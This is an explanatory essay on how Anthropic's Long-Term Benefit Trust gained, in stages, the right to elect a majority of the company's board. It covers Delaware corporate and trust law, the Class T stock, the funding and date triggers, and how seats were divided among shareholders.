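# How Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Gained the Right to Elect a Board Majority in Stages

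## Who elects a company's directors, and why Anthropic created a trust

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company, founded in 2021, that develops the Claude language models. Its shareholders elect some of its directors, and an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects the others through a special class of stock, Class T. The trust's trustees have no financial stake in the company. When Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, became a trustee in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) repeated that trustees hold no equity.

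The trust's stock gave it the right to elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three. Until it could elect a third, the other directors could outvote the ones it chose, and critics have argued that this left investors in control while the company took shape. Judging that argument requires some knowledge of company law, mostly that of Delaware, where Anthropic, like most large US companies, is incorporated.

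### Boards, share classes and charters

The Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* places a corporation's business under the direction of its board. The board hires, oversees and can replace the chief executive, who runs the company from day to day with the other managers. Unless the company's own rules require more, a majority of the directors present at a meeting can make a decision, provided enough of them attend (normally more than half of the board). If all five members of a five-person board attend, three can approve a decision, and the other two can question it and record their dissent but can't block it.

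Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, the law defers to the business judgment of directors who act loyally and carefully. A stockholder who merely dislikes a decision will therefore seldom succeed in court, and the practical remedy is to vote. Directors don't take orders from whoever elected them, since the same duties bind the whole board. Those who elect directors have influence because they choose them and can remove them later.

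By default, the voting stockholders elect the whole board together, and holders of a majority of the shares can remove a director without giving a reason. Delaware lets a company's charter instead give any class of stock the right to elect one or more directors of its own, and then only that class votes on removing them without cause. Even a class with a single share can elect most of a board if the charter provides for it. Anthropic came to have a similar arrangement. Its board had seven seats by October 2026, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counted two directors for the common stockholders, one for the voting preferred stockholders, and four seats for the trust, which owned one Class T share.

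Founders and employees mostly hold common stock. Investors in a private start-up usually buy preferred stock, in successive funding rounds with names like Series A and Series C. If someone buys the company or it winds up, preferred holders typically get paid before common holders, and they can usually convert their shares into common stock. Preferred holders have as much control as they negotiate, often a board seat or a veto over certain decisions. At Anthropic, the division between preferred and common seats applied only before its stock market listing, which it completed in November 2026 by selling the public another class of shares, Class A common stock (Anthropic, 2026).

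Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter I. Formation*, founders create a corporation by filing a charter, formally called a certificate of incorporation, with the state. The charter sets out the classes of stock and their rights, including which directors each class elects, and the company must also file any amendments. Outsiders can obtain these filings, as Zach Stein-Perlman did in 2024 when he got Anthropic's charter and its past versions from Delaware. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes what they reveal about the trust.

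Shareholders also make private contracts with one another and with the company. These contracts bind the people who sign them, and a private company need not publish them. They can matter as much as the charter. For instance, shareholders might promise in a voting agreement to back a particular candidate for a seat that the charter leaves open. The charter can also rely on these contracts for its definitions. The charter in force in early October 2026 took its definition of "Founders" from a Voting Agreement that, as loops complained, nobody outside could read.

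The Trust Agreement, which governs the trust, was also private until 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed for its listing with 33 exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the agreement among them, along with an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement. For the trust's first three years, therefore, outsiders debated its independence without being able to read its rules.

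### The public benefit corporation and its gap

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a benefit to society that it will pursue alongside profit. Delaware authorised the form in 2013. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, a law firm's briefing, counts nearly two dozen such companies that are publicly traded or plan to be. Anthropic's 2021 charter described its public benefit as developing AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", as Willison (2026) found in filings that Stein-Perlman shared. Later versions replaced that phrase with "the long term benefit of humanity".

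The directors of such a company must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. When Anthropic introduced the trust in September 2023, it described this balancing as something the law permits. But the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* says the board "shall" manage the company in a way that strikes the balance, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the listing, likewise uses the phrase "required to balance". The difference between "may" and "must" is small in practice, because a director meets the duty with any informed and disinterested decision unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. A board can therefore choose to give the public benefit great weight or little.

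The public benefit corporation form does protect a board that turns down money for the sake of its mission. When an ordinary Delaware company sells control, courts can apply the *Revlon* standard and examine whether the directors sought the best price for stockholders. In July 2026, in the first Delaware decision on the point, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that courts cannot apply this standard to the directors of a public benefit corporation. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) traces the ruling to the balancing duty. But this protection does nothing to constrain directors who don't want to serve the public.

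Members of the public cannot make directors balance stockholders' interests with the public benefit. Under the Delaware Code, directors owe a person no duty on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, and only stockholders who hold at least 2% of the shares, alone or together, can sue to enforce the balance. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports a $965 billion valuation for May 2026, which made 2% of Anthropic worth roughly $19 billion. For a listed company, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million is about 24,000 shares, an amount that far more stockholders can reach.

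The law also requires the company to report to stockholders at least every two years on how it has served its stated benefit. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) goes beyond this minimum. It is the first of a planned annual series addressed to the public, and it closes with commentary from the trust. Such reports can embarrass a board, but they don't give anyone the power to replace it.

Anthropic said it created the trust because directors face pressure to serve stockholders' financial interests, even where the law allows for wider ones. Stockholders hold the rights to elect, remove and sue directors, and companies often pay directors in stock. Anthropic argued that this matters more as a company's externalities grow, meaning the costs and benefits that fall on people who never agreed to a deal. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain over terms, but the general public has no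 contract to bargain over. Anthropic expected AI to affect the public on an unprecedented scale before laws had caught up, bringing large benefits as well as national security risks, economic disruption and even threats to humanity.

Anthropic expected the trust to involve itself in rarer and larger decisions than ordinary commercial ones. Its example was making sure that leaders have reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks when they are tempted to be first to market.

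The trust solves only part of this problem. Class T stock lets it elect and remove directors but does little to help it sue them over the balancing duty, because one share with no economic rights falls far short of 2% of Anthropic or $2 million of stock. The trust's influence over the company therefore comes almost entirely from board seats, so it matters a great deal how many it had and when.

### How the trust works

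Anthropic's outside lawyers designed and drafted the arrangement: John Morley, a professor at Yale Law School, and David Berger and Amy Simmerman, partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Noah Feldman and Seth Berman, of Harvard Law School and the consultancy Ethical Compass Advisors, worked closely with them and with the company. Anthropic also credits the whole group with "red teaming" the structure, or deliberately attacking it to find its weak points. Much of what outsiders knew about the trust's internal rules before October 2026 came from *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an October 2023 article by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who knew the arrangement well but were also the company's own counsel.

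In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for beneficiaries, such as the children of someone who has died, and the beneficiaries can go to court if the trustees misbehave. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose and has no beneficiaries. Under the Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020), such a trust is not invalid for lacking an identifiable beneficiary. The trust's purpose mirrors the company's. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines its pursuit of profit with its mission and with a commitment to the people its conduct affects.

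A trust with no beneficiaries needs someone else who can hold the trustees to its purpose. In Delaware, the trust's founding document appoints that person, and the Court of Chancery, the state's court for corporate and trust disputes, can appoint one if nobody is able and willing to serve. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, which took effect in August 2025 and covers existing trusts, calls this person an "enforcer". People with only a general public interest in the purpose cannot ask the court to appoint one unless the trust's terms allow it.

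The trust exists for humanity's benefit, but Morley and colleagues report that the power to enforce it in court lies with Anthropic and with groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company's equity for long enough. One commenter on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* worried that this was a loophole. The commenter later heard, but could not verify, that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trust breaks its own rules.

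The design calls for five voting trustees. A Delaware trust institution also serves as administrative trustee, with a narrow role that keeps the trust under Delaware law. Anthropic's board chose the first five voting trustees after a year-long search, and since then the sitting trustees have had the power to choose new ones. Terms last one year so that trustees' peers regularly review them. Before making an appointment, the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but Morley and colleagues mention no veto. The trustees may also ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, though the company can withhold some, for example to protect customers' confidential data.

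This gives investors no say in choosing trustees, but the company picked the first trustees and is consulted on every successor. Turnover has been considerable, and even after the physicist Chris Stubbs joined in October 2026, Kahn counted four trustees and one vacancy.

### From committee to trust

In a footnote to its 2023 announcement of the trust, Anthropic disclosed that its 2021 Series A funding documents had already provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" with the power to elect directors. The committee was not due to elect its first director until 2023. Anthropic used the intervening time to rework the legal structure and look for suitable people, and the trust replaced the committee. When the Series C round closed in May 2023, the company amended its charter to create the Class T stock. The same deal added a board seat for Series C and later investors.

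The wait for a first director elected on behalf of the mission was therefore planned from 2021, rather than a result of the redesign. Investors in the first big round agreed to about two years without such a director. The 2023 charter then allowed up to four more years before the trust could elect a majority, on the theory that a young company works best with simple governance. The criticism that the trust's power came too late applies to the 2021 design as well as the later schedule.

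Under that schedule, the trust first had the right to elect one of Anthropic's five directors. The number rose to two and then to three, a majority, as dates passed or as the company raised enough money. Anthropic raised money quickly, and the last step came in November 2024, about two and a half years before the deadline. The trust still had to find and elect a director for each seat. In early October 2026, it had the right to elect four of the board's seven directors, but one of those four seats was vacant.

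## What the Class T stock allows the trust to do

Anthropic's charter deals with the trust mainly in two places. In the version in force in June 2024, Article IV(D) set out the terms of the Class T stock over about five pages, and Article VIII(B) divided the board's seats among the classes of stock. Stein-Perlman, who read the whole document for *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found little else unusual except the company's mission and the rules on amendment. A separate contract with the company gives the trustees their access to information.

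### Electing and removing directors

The Class T stock mainly lets the trust fill a set number of board seats. Nobody else votes on those seats, and the trust holds all the Class T stock, so the trustees decide who fills them. By default, Delaware law lets stockholders act by signing a written consent, so a sole holder doesn't need to call a meeting. The trustees must consult the company on what Morley and colleagues call "certain key matters", but these lawyers don't mention any requirement that the board approve a new director.

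A private contract, the Voting Agreement, might have limited the trust's freedom to choose directors. The September 2026 charter exempted the trust's entry into that agreement from its rules on transferring Class T stock. From this, loops inferred that the trust was a party to the agreement, and thought it might require the trust to choose directors in a certain way, but this was a guess because outsiders couldn't read the agreement.

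The trust can also remove the directors it elects. Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, described both powers, and the company's 2026 listing filing repeated them, adding only that the trust "generally" has this authority. Under Delaware's default rule, the trust does not need a reason to remove a director. Without this power, trustees who had misjudged a candidate would have to wait for the director's term to end. If a director commits serious misconduct, Delaware law by default also lets the stockholders as a whole vote on removal.

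When one of its directors leaves, the trust can elect a successor. Nobody has reported a deadline for doing so, and no one casts that seat's vote while it is empty. Jay Kreps, whom the trust had elected, resigned in May 2026, and by early October the trustees had not replaced him.

### Votes and money

Anthropic confirmed in the listing filing that Class T stock carries no vote on the matters that go to stockholders generally. Other holders elect the remaining directors and vote on proposals such as mergers. The June 2024 charter also excluded Class T votes from the 75% or 85% stockholder vote needed to change the trust's rights, so the trust could not use its own stock to oppose such a change.

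The trust therefore can't vote against a merger as a stockholder, but it can influence one through the directors it elects, because a Delaware board must approve a merger agreement before stockholders vote on it. Those directors can decline to approve the deal if they are a majority of the board, but can only argue against it if they are a minority.

The Class T stock is worth almost nothing as an investment. In 2023 Morley and colleagues called its financial claim "very small" because there were few shares and their economic rights were limited. The 2026 filing describes no economic rights. The trust's main asset therefore brings in no dividends to pay for staff or lawyers, so the trustees must find those resources elsewhere.

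Until September 2026 the trust held 1,000 Class T shares. A charter amendment that month combined them into one share through a reverse split. The trust lost no power, because it still owned the whole class, and the right to elect directors belongs to the class regardless of how many shares it contains. Class T holders also do not vote share for share alongside other stockholders or receive a dividend on each share, so the smaller number did not affect the trust in those ways either.

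### Advance notice

Class T stock also comes with what Anthropic calls "protective provisions", which require only that the company tell the trust before taking certain actions. Morley and colleagues describe these as key actions by the board that may materially affect the company's business or organisation. In an ordinary start-up investment, protective provisions are usually vetoes, so the company might need the preferred holders' consent to sell itself or issue certain new shares.

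Two examples are known from the charter:

- **Sales of shares.** The June 2024 version required Anthropic to give the trust five calendar days' notice before selling or transferring stock with 50% or more of the total votes.
- **Transfers of models.** By September 2026, according to loops, the trust was also entitled to notice before Anthropic transferred a sufficiently capable model.

The trust's right to notice of share sales began only in July 2024, when the trust also gained the right to elect a second director. Anthropic's 2023 announcement gave no later starting date for the protective provisions in general, so some of them may have applied from the beginning.

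Stein-Perlman would have preferred a threshold of 2% to one of 50%, though he didn't know what downsides the lower figure would have for the company. With a 50% threshold, Anthropic could sell an investor 40% of the votes, enough to change the balance among stockholders, without triggering this clause. He thought the protections in Article IV(D) looked good overall and were consistent with a sincere attempt to make the trust independent, but said he lacked the background to spot a well-hidden loophole.

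Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. This is accurate in the sense that directors elected by the trust can outvote the others, but according to the published accounts of the charter, the trustees themselves have no general veto over the company's business. The clearest exception is that, on loops's reading, nobody could convert the Class T share into ordinary common stock without the trust's consent.

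In July 2024, when the trust could elect two of the five directors, five days' notice of a large share sale would have let the trustees argue with the board, ask their directors to object, or speak out in public, but the other three directors could still have gone ahead. From November 2024, when the trust gained the right to elect a third director, the trustees could in principle respond to such a notice by electing a majority that would vote against the sale. However, five calendar days may include a weekend, and few people will join the board of a major AI company at such short notice. The trustees would need either sitting directors who shared their concern or candidates ready to join.

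Anthropic deliberately left the decision with the board. In 2023 it wrote that it expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence" on the way to transformative AI, and that a majority of directors would eventually be accountable to the trust as well as to stockholders. A veto would have let trustees, who must follow the trust's purpose and are not accountable to investors, stop a deal directly.

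### Asking for information

Trustees need to know what is happening inside the company to judge directors or use a warning well, so they rely on their contractual right to request information. The contract also lets them ask the company for resources such as staff time or expert help, which probably matters because the stock pays nothing. The drawback is that they then depend on the company they are supposed to check.

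According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic may refuse a request if granting it would expose customers' confidential data or involve "clearly unreasonable expense or effort that manifestly exceeds the benefit" to the trust. A request that is merely inconvenient or costly wouldn't meet the standard for expense. The exception for customers could limit the trust more, because trustees worried about how people misuse a model might want evidence from customers' use of it, and some of that evidence is likely to be confidential.

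Delaware law separately lets a director inspect the company's books and records for purposes reasonably related to the job, so a trust-elected director may see material that the trustees can't. But the director has a duty to keep the company's secrets, and so may not be free to share all of it with them.

### Choosing directors without commanding them

The trustees can explain their concerns to the directors they elect and advise them. Kahn reports that the trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks and its effects on society. They can't tell a director how to vote, and a director who simply obeyed them might breach the duties that every director owes.

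The trustees' initial choice of a director probably matters more than their power to re-elect or remove that person later. For example, the trust elected Reed Hastings, the billionaire co-founder of Netflix, who has little need of the board seat and so little reason to fear losing it. If the trustees want a director who will take a catastrophic risk seriously when a competitor is about to release a model first, they should elect someone who already thinks that way.

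Removing a director is a cruder way to influence the board. The board loses an experienced member, and staff and investors may conclude that the company's overseers have fallen out. Trustees could try to control a decision by dismissing one director after another until they found someone who agreed with them. The law doesn't clearly forbid this, but each replacement would still have to study the question and form their own view, and good candidates might decline a seat offered on such terms.

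### An example: a disputed model release

Suppose that in early October 2026 Anthropic had finished a new model and the chief executive wanted to release it within days, but the trustees believed the tests for catastrophic misuse were incomplete.

The trustees would first need to know about the problem. They might hear of it while advising the company's leaders, and they could ask for the test results under their information agreement. The known notice provisions might not help, because letting customers use a model through an app or a paid service is probably not a "transfer" of the model. That term sounds more like handing the model itself to someone else.

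They could then urge the chief executive to wait. If he refused, they could not order him to, because he answers to the board. They could take their concerns to the directors, starting with Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, both of whom the trust had elected. Those two made up the board's safety and risk committee in late October, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report.

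Any director could press for the full board to discuss the release. The board then had six members and one vacancy. If Narasimhan, Liddell and Hastings voted to delay and the other three voted to go ahead, the vote would be tied. The September 2026 charter let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director without a conflict of interest in the vote. Dario Amodei, who was both chief executive and a director, could therefore have decided in favour of release, even though the trust had the right to elect a majority of the board.

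If the trustees had filled their fourth seat with someone who agreed with them, the vote would have been four to three for delay. Unless a private contract required further approval, the board could then have told the chief executive to wait, and replaced him if he refused. With the seat still empty, an attempt to replace him could also have failed. He would almost certainly have had a conflict of interest in a vote about his own job, and so no casting vote, but a tied motion fails even without one.

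The three directors might also have disagreed with the trustees, concluding in good faith from the same test results that the model was safe enough. The trustees could not have overruled them. The trust could have removed them and elected others, but the new directors would have needed time to learn the facts, and the company could have released the model in the meantime, leaving them to decide only on later models.

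In the first stage of the schedule, the trust could elect only one of five directors, so it would have lost this dispute however quickly and firmly it acted. The other four directors could have outvoted the trust's director, and electing someone else to that seat would not have changed the count.

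## The dates and funding totals that set the schedule

For about a year, the trust could elect only one director. It gained the right to elect a second in July 2024 and a third in November 2024. The board stayed at five seats, so shareholders lost a seat each time.

| Stage | Trigger | Date | Trust's seats | Other seats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One seat | Creation of the Class T stock | 2023 | 1 | 4 |
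| Two seats | A funding milestone or the passage of time | July 2024 | 2 | 3 |
| Majority | Eight months after the board determines that $6 billion has been raised, or 24 May 2027 if that is earlier | November 2024 | 3 | 2 |

The trust was slow to use its right to elect directors. Its first director joined the board in May 2024, and Anthropic did not announce until April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust made up a majority.

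### What triggered each stage

The right to one seat came with the Class T stock, which Anthropic created when its Series C round closed in May 2023. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the plan was for the trust to elect its first director that September.

The second seat is the least well documented. At the end of May 2024, TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reported that the trust would be able to elect two directors from July and three from November, based on fundraising milestones the company had already passed. TIME's sources were a copy of the charter and Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel. Neither TIME nor Stein-Perlman gives the funding total that triggered the second seat. Morley and colleagues say both increases depended on either time or fundraising, so the second seat probably had a fallback date as well.

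It probably also had a built-in delay, since Anthropic had passed the milestone by May but the right didn't begin until July. If the delay was eight months, as it was for the third seat, the board would have recorded the smaller total around November 2023, though this is a guess based only on the dates.

For the third seat there is an exact rule, which a commenter on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quoted from Article VIII of the June 2024 charter. The Final Phase-In Date is the earlier of two dates. One is the close of business on 24 May 2027. The other comes "eight months following the date on which the Board of Directors determines" that the company has reached $6 billion in Total Funds Raised. If *D* is the day of the board's determination, then:

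Final Phase-In Date = the earlier of (*D* + 8 months) and 24 May 2027

Outsiders learned these details late. In 2023 Anthropic mentioned only "time- and funding-based milestones" and promised that the trust would elect a majority "within 4 years". One forum commenter counted four years from that announcement and concluded that the deadline was September 2027. The deadline in the charter was about four months earlier, because the four years ran from the Series C round.

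In May 2024, Stein-Perlman (2024) complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the milestones were unspecified, and urged Anthropic to say whether and when the trust had elected directors. After TIME published the dates, he wrote that he no longer cared about seeing the milestones, though he still worried about investors' power over the trust. By then Anthropic had met the last condition, and only the eight-month wait remained. After November 2024, the commenter who quoted the rule was still inferring from press reports of Anthropic's funding that the trust "probably" had its three seats, which a reply confirmed.

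### Counting back from November 2024

Eight months before November 2024 is March 2024, so the board must have made its determination around then. The same commenter listed Anthropic's funding from press reports, and the list shows a very large payment in that month:

| Date | New money | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | $124 million | $0.12 billion |
| 2022 | $580 million | $0.70 billion |
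| May 2023 | $450 million | $1.15 billion |
| August 2023 | $100 million | $1.25 billion |
| September 2023 | $1.25 billion from Amazon | $2.50 billion |
| March 2024 | $2.75 billion from Amazon | $5.25 billion |

The total falls short of $6 billion because the table leaves out most of Google's money. In May 2024, TIME put Amazon's and Google's combined investment at about $6 billion. Subtracting Amazon's $4 billion leaves about $2 billion for Google, although some of that may already be in the table, since Google joined the May 2023 round. Including all of Google's money brings the total at the end of March 2024 to between $6.8 billion and $7.3 billion. Without Amazon's March payment, it would have been $4.5 billion at most.

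TIME's overall figure is a little higher, at $7 billion raised in the previous year on top of the $0.7 billion from 2021 and 2022. Without Amazon's March payment, that total also drops to about $5 billion, so the payment probably carried Anthropic past $6 billion. This estimate assumes that Google had paid most of its share by March, and press figures often mix money paid with money promised.

Israel told TIME that neither Amazon nor Google owned voting shares, so the board seats that Amazon's investment shifted to the trust came from other investors, who did hold votes.

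### Whether promised money counted

The rule depends on what Total Funds Raised includes, and the wording the commenter quoted doesn't settle this. Large investors often pay in instalments, sometimes with conditions. Companies also borrow and issue notes that can later convert into shares. Employees may sell existing shares to investors, in which case the money goes to the employees rather than the company. A definition could reasonably include or exclude most of these.

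The dates suggest that the funding total counted money received rather than money promised. Amazon's September 2023 payment was a first instalment. If the whole $4 billion had counted from that day, the total would have stood at $5.25 billion, and $750 million from Google would have been enough to reach the threshold. The board could then have made its determination in late 2023, and the trust would have gained its majority in the middle of 2024 rather than in November. It's also possible that promises counted and the board took a few months to act.

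Counting only the cash received makes the trust's power lag behind the company's plans, because a company can hire people and order computer chips on the strength of a firm promise. But if promises count, the trust could gain a majority based on money Anthropic never receives, since an investor might not pay the later instalments.

### What would have happened without the money

Fundraising brought the trust's third seat forward by two and a half years. If Anthropic had never reached $6 billion in funding, the trust would have gained that seat on 24 May 2027.

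The funding rule could easily have had much less effect. It made a difference only if the board made its determination before 24 September 2026, eight months ahead of the fixed date. Before then, each month of delay in reaching $6 billion would have set the trust back a month. When the Series C round closed in May 2023, Anthropic had raised about $1.15 billion in total, less than a fifth of the threshold. It reached the threshold in about ten months, though someone reading the charter at the time might well have expected it to take several years.

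If Anthropic had raised money slowly, it would also have been a smaller company with weaker models, and a late majority would have mattered less. A more informative case is one in which Anthropic grew exactly as it did but the charter contained only the fixed date. The trust would then still have lacked the right to elect a majority in May 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion in a single round, and in October 2026, when the company filed for its stock market listing. It could have elected only a minority of the board throughout the years in which Anthropic became one of the most valuable companies in the world.

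### Why the charter used both a date and a sum

In 2023, Anthropic gave two reasons for phasing in the trust's power. The structure was experimental, and a gradual start would let the company correct mistakes. A company's effects on the public also tend to grow as it matures, which makes checks and balances more important later. The dates and funding totals in the rule roughly match these reasons. The company gains experience with the experiment over time, regardless of how much it raises, and the amount raised is a rough measure of the company's size.

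The fixed date ensured that the trust would get its majority even if Anthropic stopped raising money. A company might stop because it had failed, or because it had become profitable enough to fund itself, in which case it could have a huge effect on the world without reaching the funding total. The date also limited how long a reluctant board could delay the majority.

A schedule with only a date could not have sped up if AI progress accelerated. Nobody in May 2023 knew how capable AI would be in May 2027, and four years, though a normal length of time in corporate affairs, can cover several generations of AI models.

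Funding is fairly directly connected to that progress. Anthropic argued in the same announcement that its safety research depends on building frontier models, the most advanced in the field, and that commercial success helps pay for them. A company with $6 billion can train much larger models than one with $1 billion. Cumulative funding also never falls, so a bad year doesn't raise the question of whether the trust should give back a seat. Bank records and signed contracts can settle most disputes about the total.

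Another argument for the funding trigger, which Anthropic didn't make, is that each funding round brings in investors who expect a return or gives existing ones more at stake. Tying the trust's seats to funding gives the trust more power to counter this financial pressure as it increases.

But under the charter's rule, the existing board negotiates an investment, and the trust gains power after the money comes in. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told TIME that Anthropic's hardest test might come when it needed more capital to keep up. The board might then feel obliged to partner with a big technology company or accept other damaging terms. Amazon had made both of its payments by March 2024, two months before the trust's first director joined the board. If the danger lies in the terms of an investment, a trigger that depends on completing the investment is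 poorly suited to preventing it.

### Leaving the determination to the board

The eight months started when the board determined that total funding had reached $6 billion, not when the money reached Anthropic's bank account. Funding arrives in pieces, with conditions and in different legal forms, so somebody has to add it up, and a formal board decision sets a definite start date. Without that date, the trust and the shareholders might have disagreed for months about who had the right to fill a seat, and the losing side could have challenged whatever the board had decided in the meantime.

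The drawback is that the directors who stood to lose their majority decided when the countdown began. The trust had elected none of the directors serving in March 2024. The quoted rule sets no deadline for the determination, so a majority of those directors could have delayed it, or read Total Funds Raised narrowly and concluded that Anthropic hadn't yet raised the required amount.

If they had waited until September 2024, the trust's majority would have been delayed until May 2025. Few outsiders could have objected, because Stein-Perlman posted the charter only in June 2024 and the board's calculations were private. The delay would also have postponed the date, one year after the Final Phase-In Date, when the trust's rights became harder for shareholders to change.

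The directors' freedom had limits. A board that refused to acknowledge an obvious fact would have risked breaching its duties, and the trust, as the only holder of Class T stock, could probably have asked a court to enforce the charter. The trustees could also have used their information rights to request the funding figures. In any case, a delay by the board would have stopped mattering in May 2027.

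The board seems to have acted within weeks of the payment that probably took the total past $6 billion, so there is no sign that it stalled. Still, the charter could have avoided relying on the board's good faith, for example by letting the trustees demand a determination within 30 days or by having the company's auditor certify the total.

### The eight-month wait

Anthropic didn't explain the eight-month wait in its 2023 announcement, but the most likely purpose is to give people time to prepare. The company had needed a year to find its first trustees, and directors are probably no easier to recruit, since many of the best-informed candidates have ties to competitors, customers or investors. The wait would also give notice to any director about to lose a seat. Investors might hesitate to pay if their money immediately changed who controls the board, and the wait would keep the two events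 separate.

During those eight months, though, the old majority can still spend the new money, approve the training and release of models, sign long contracts and negotiate the next round of funding. If Anthropic's effects on society called for a stronger check once funding reached $6 billion, then an eight-month delay in that check was built into the schedule.

The trust doesn't seem to have used the time to find directors. Its appointees became a majority of the board 17 months after the Final Phase-In Date, or about 25 months after the board's determination. A longer wait might not have helped, since the trustees could have started looking for candidates at any time. When TIME published the dates, two of the trust's five trustee seats were vacant, which may have slowed the search.

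### Revenue and model capability as alternatives

Anthropic didn't say why it preferred funding to other measures of its effect on society, so any comparison has to rest on inference. Revenue, the most obvious alternative, reflects how much people use a company's products, and so gives some indication of the jobs those products might change and the opportunities for misuse. A board would also find it hard to hold revenue down just to keep the trust from electing directors, because that would hurt the business.

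However, an AI company spends investors' money on building a model before customers pay to use it, and the model can be dangerous before it is released. A trigger of $6 billion in annual revenue would almost certainly have given the trust its majority later than $6 billion in funding did. By May 2026, Anthropic had reported run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of more than $47 billion, far above that threshold.

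The funding threshold became small just as quickly, as the $65 billion round that month was more than ten times the total that had triggered the trust's majority. The fixed sum worked in the trust's favour, because the lawyers set it in 2023, before the cost of competing in AI rose enormously. If the threshold had risen with the industry's spending, the trust might have waited much longer for its majority.

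Funding could also have understated Anthropic's effect on society. Dario Amodei told TIME in 2024 that Anthropic could stay competitive with richer rivals as long as it could "do more with less". If he was right, its models could have had large effects while its funding total was still modest, and the trust would have been waiting for a total that was no longer a good measure of those effects.

A trigger based on what the models can do would most closely match the risks that led Anthropic to create the trust. The company already had some of the process this would require. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to the dangers of each model, Anthropic committed to sharing the results of its capability evaluations with both the board and the trust, according to a passage quoted in the comments on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. A charter can evidently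 include such a condition too, as Anthropic's did for the trust's right to notice of model transfers.

But capability is much harder to measure than money. Anthropic designs and runs many of its own tests, and directors who were about to lose their majority would have had a reason to accept a lenient one. Experts can disagree about whether a model has a dangerous ability or has only done well on an artificial task. A Delaware judge could check a funding total against bank statements, but would struggle to settle that kind of disagreement. Investors would also have had little idea when control might change. And if the trust had to wait eight months after a model crossed the threshold, the threshold would need to be well below the level of capability that anyone was worried about.

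The rule already took the earlier of two dates, and the charter could have added a third based on capability. This could have brought the trust's majority forward but not delayed it. With the same eight-month wait, though, a model would have had to reach the capability threshold before March 2024 to make any difference.

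## The seats and votes kept by preferred and common shareholders

As of October 2026, shareholders elected three of Anthropic's seven directors, and the trust elected the other four. Holders of common stock elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chair of its board. Holders of voting preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital.

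Two of the three therefore ran the company, and the third came from an investor. Founders and investors can want different things. A founder may accept a lower return to keep control of the company's direction, while a venture capital firm has to pay back its backers.

### The preferred director

Anthropic added Razavi's seat for Series C and later investors in 2023, alongside the trust's stock. It wanted the board to represent investors' views directly "into the future", and the seat guaranteed them one director even after the trust could elect a majority.

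The charter calls this person the "Electing Preferred Director" and the people who choose her the "Electing Preferred Holders". In June 2024, Stein-Perlman didn't know who those holders were. According to loops, the private Voting Agreement defined them. Anthropic's 2023 statement limits the voters to Series C and later investors, but loops describes them as the voting preferred shareholders in general, so it isn't clear whether earlier investors could also vote.

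Venture-backed companies commonly reserve board seats for particular classes of stock. In a model voting agreement from NVCA (2025), the US venture capital association, common holders elect two directors as a separate class, and common and preferred holders vote together to fill the remaining seats. Anthropic's board in October 2026 had a similar structure, except that the trust filled the remaining seats.

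### How the seats were divided at each stage

| Period | Trust | Preferred | Common, or common and preferred together | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From 2023 | 1 | 1 | 3 (inferred) | 5 |
| From July 2024 | 2 | 1 | 2 (inferred) | 5 |
| From November 2024 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| October 2026 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

The November 2024 row follows *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, which reports that the preferred holders and the holders of "Voting Common Stock" would control the other two seats at the final stage. The last row is loops's count. For the first two periods, the table takes the trust's seats from Morley and colleagues, assumes the preferred holders had one seat throughout, and subtracts both from five. Common holders may have elected the remaining directors alone, or the two groups may have elected some of them together, as in the NVCA model.

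If this is right, investors kept their own seat throughout 2024, and both seats that passed to the trust came from the common holders or a joint vote. Founders and employees would then have given up more of the board than investors did.

The final stage of the five-seat plan also had room for only one Amodei unless the trust elected the other. A seven-seat board solved that problem by giving common holders a second seat and the trust a fourth. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) dates the trust's right to four seats to February 2026. The board had grown by April, when Anthropic named seven directors, including both Amodeis.

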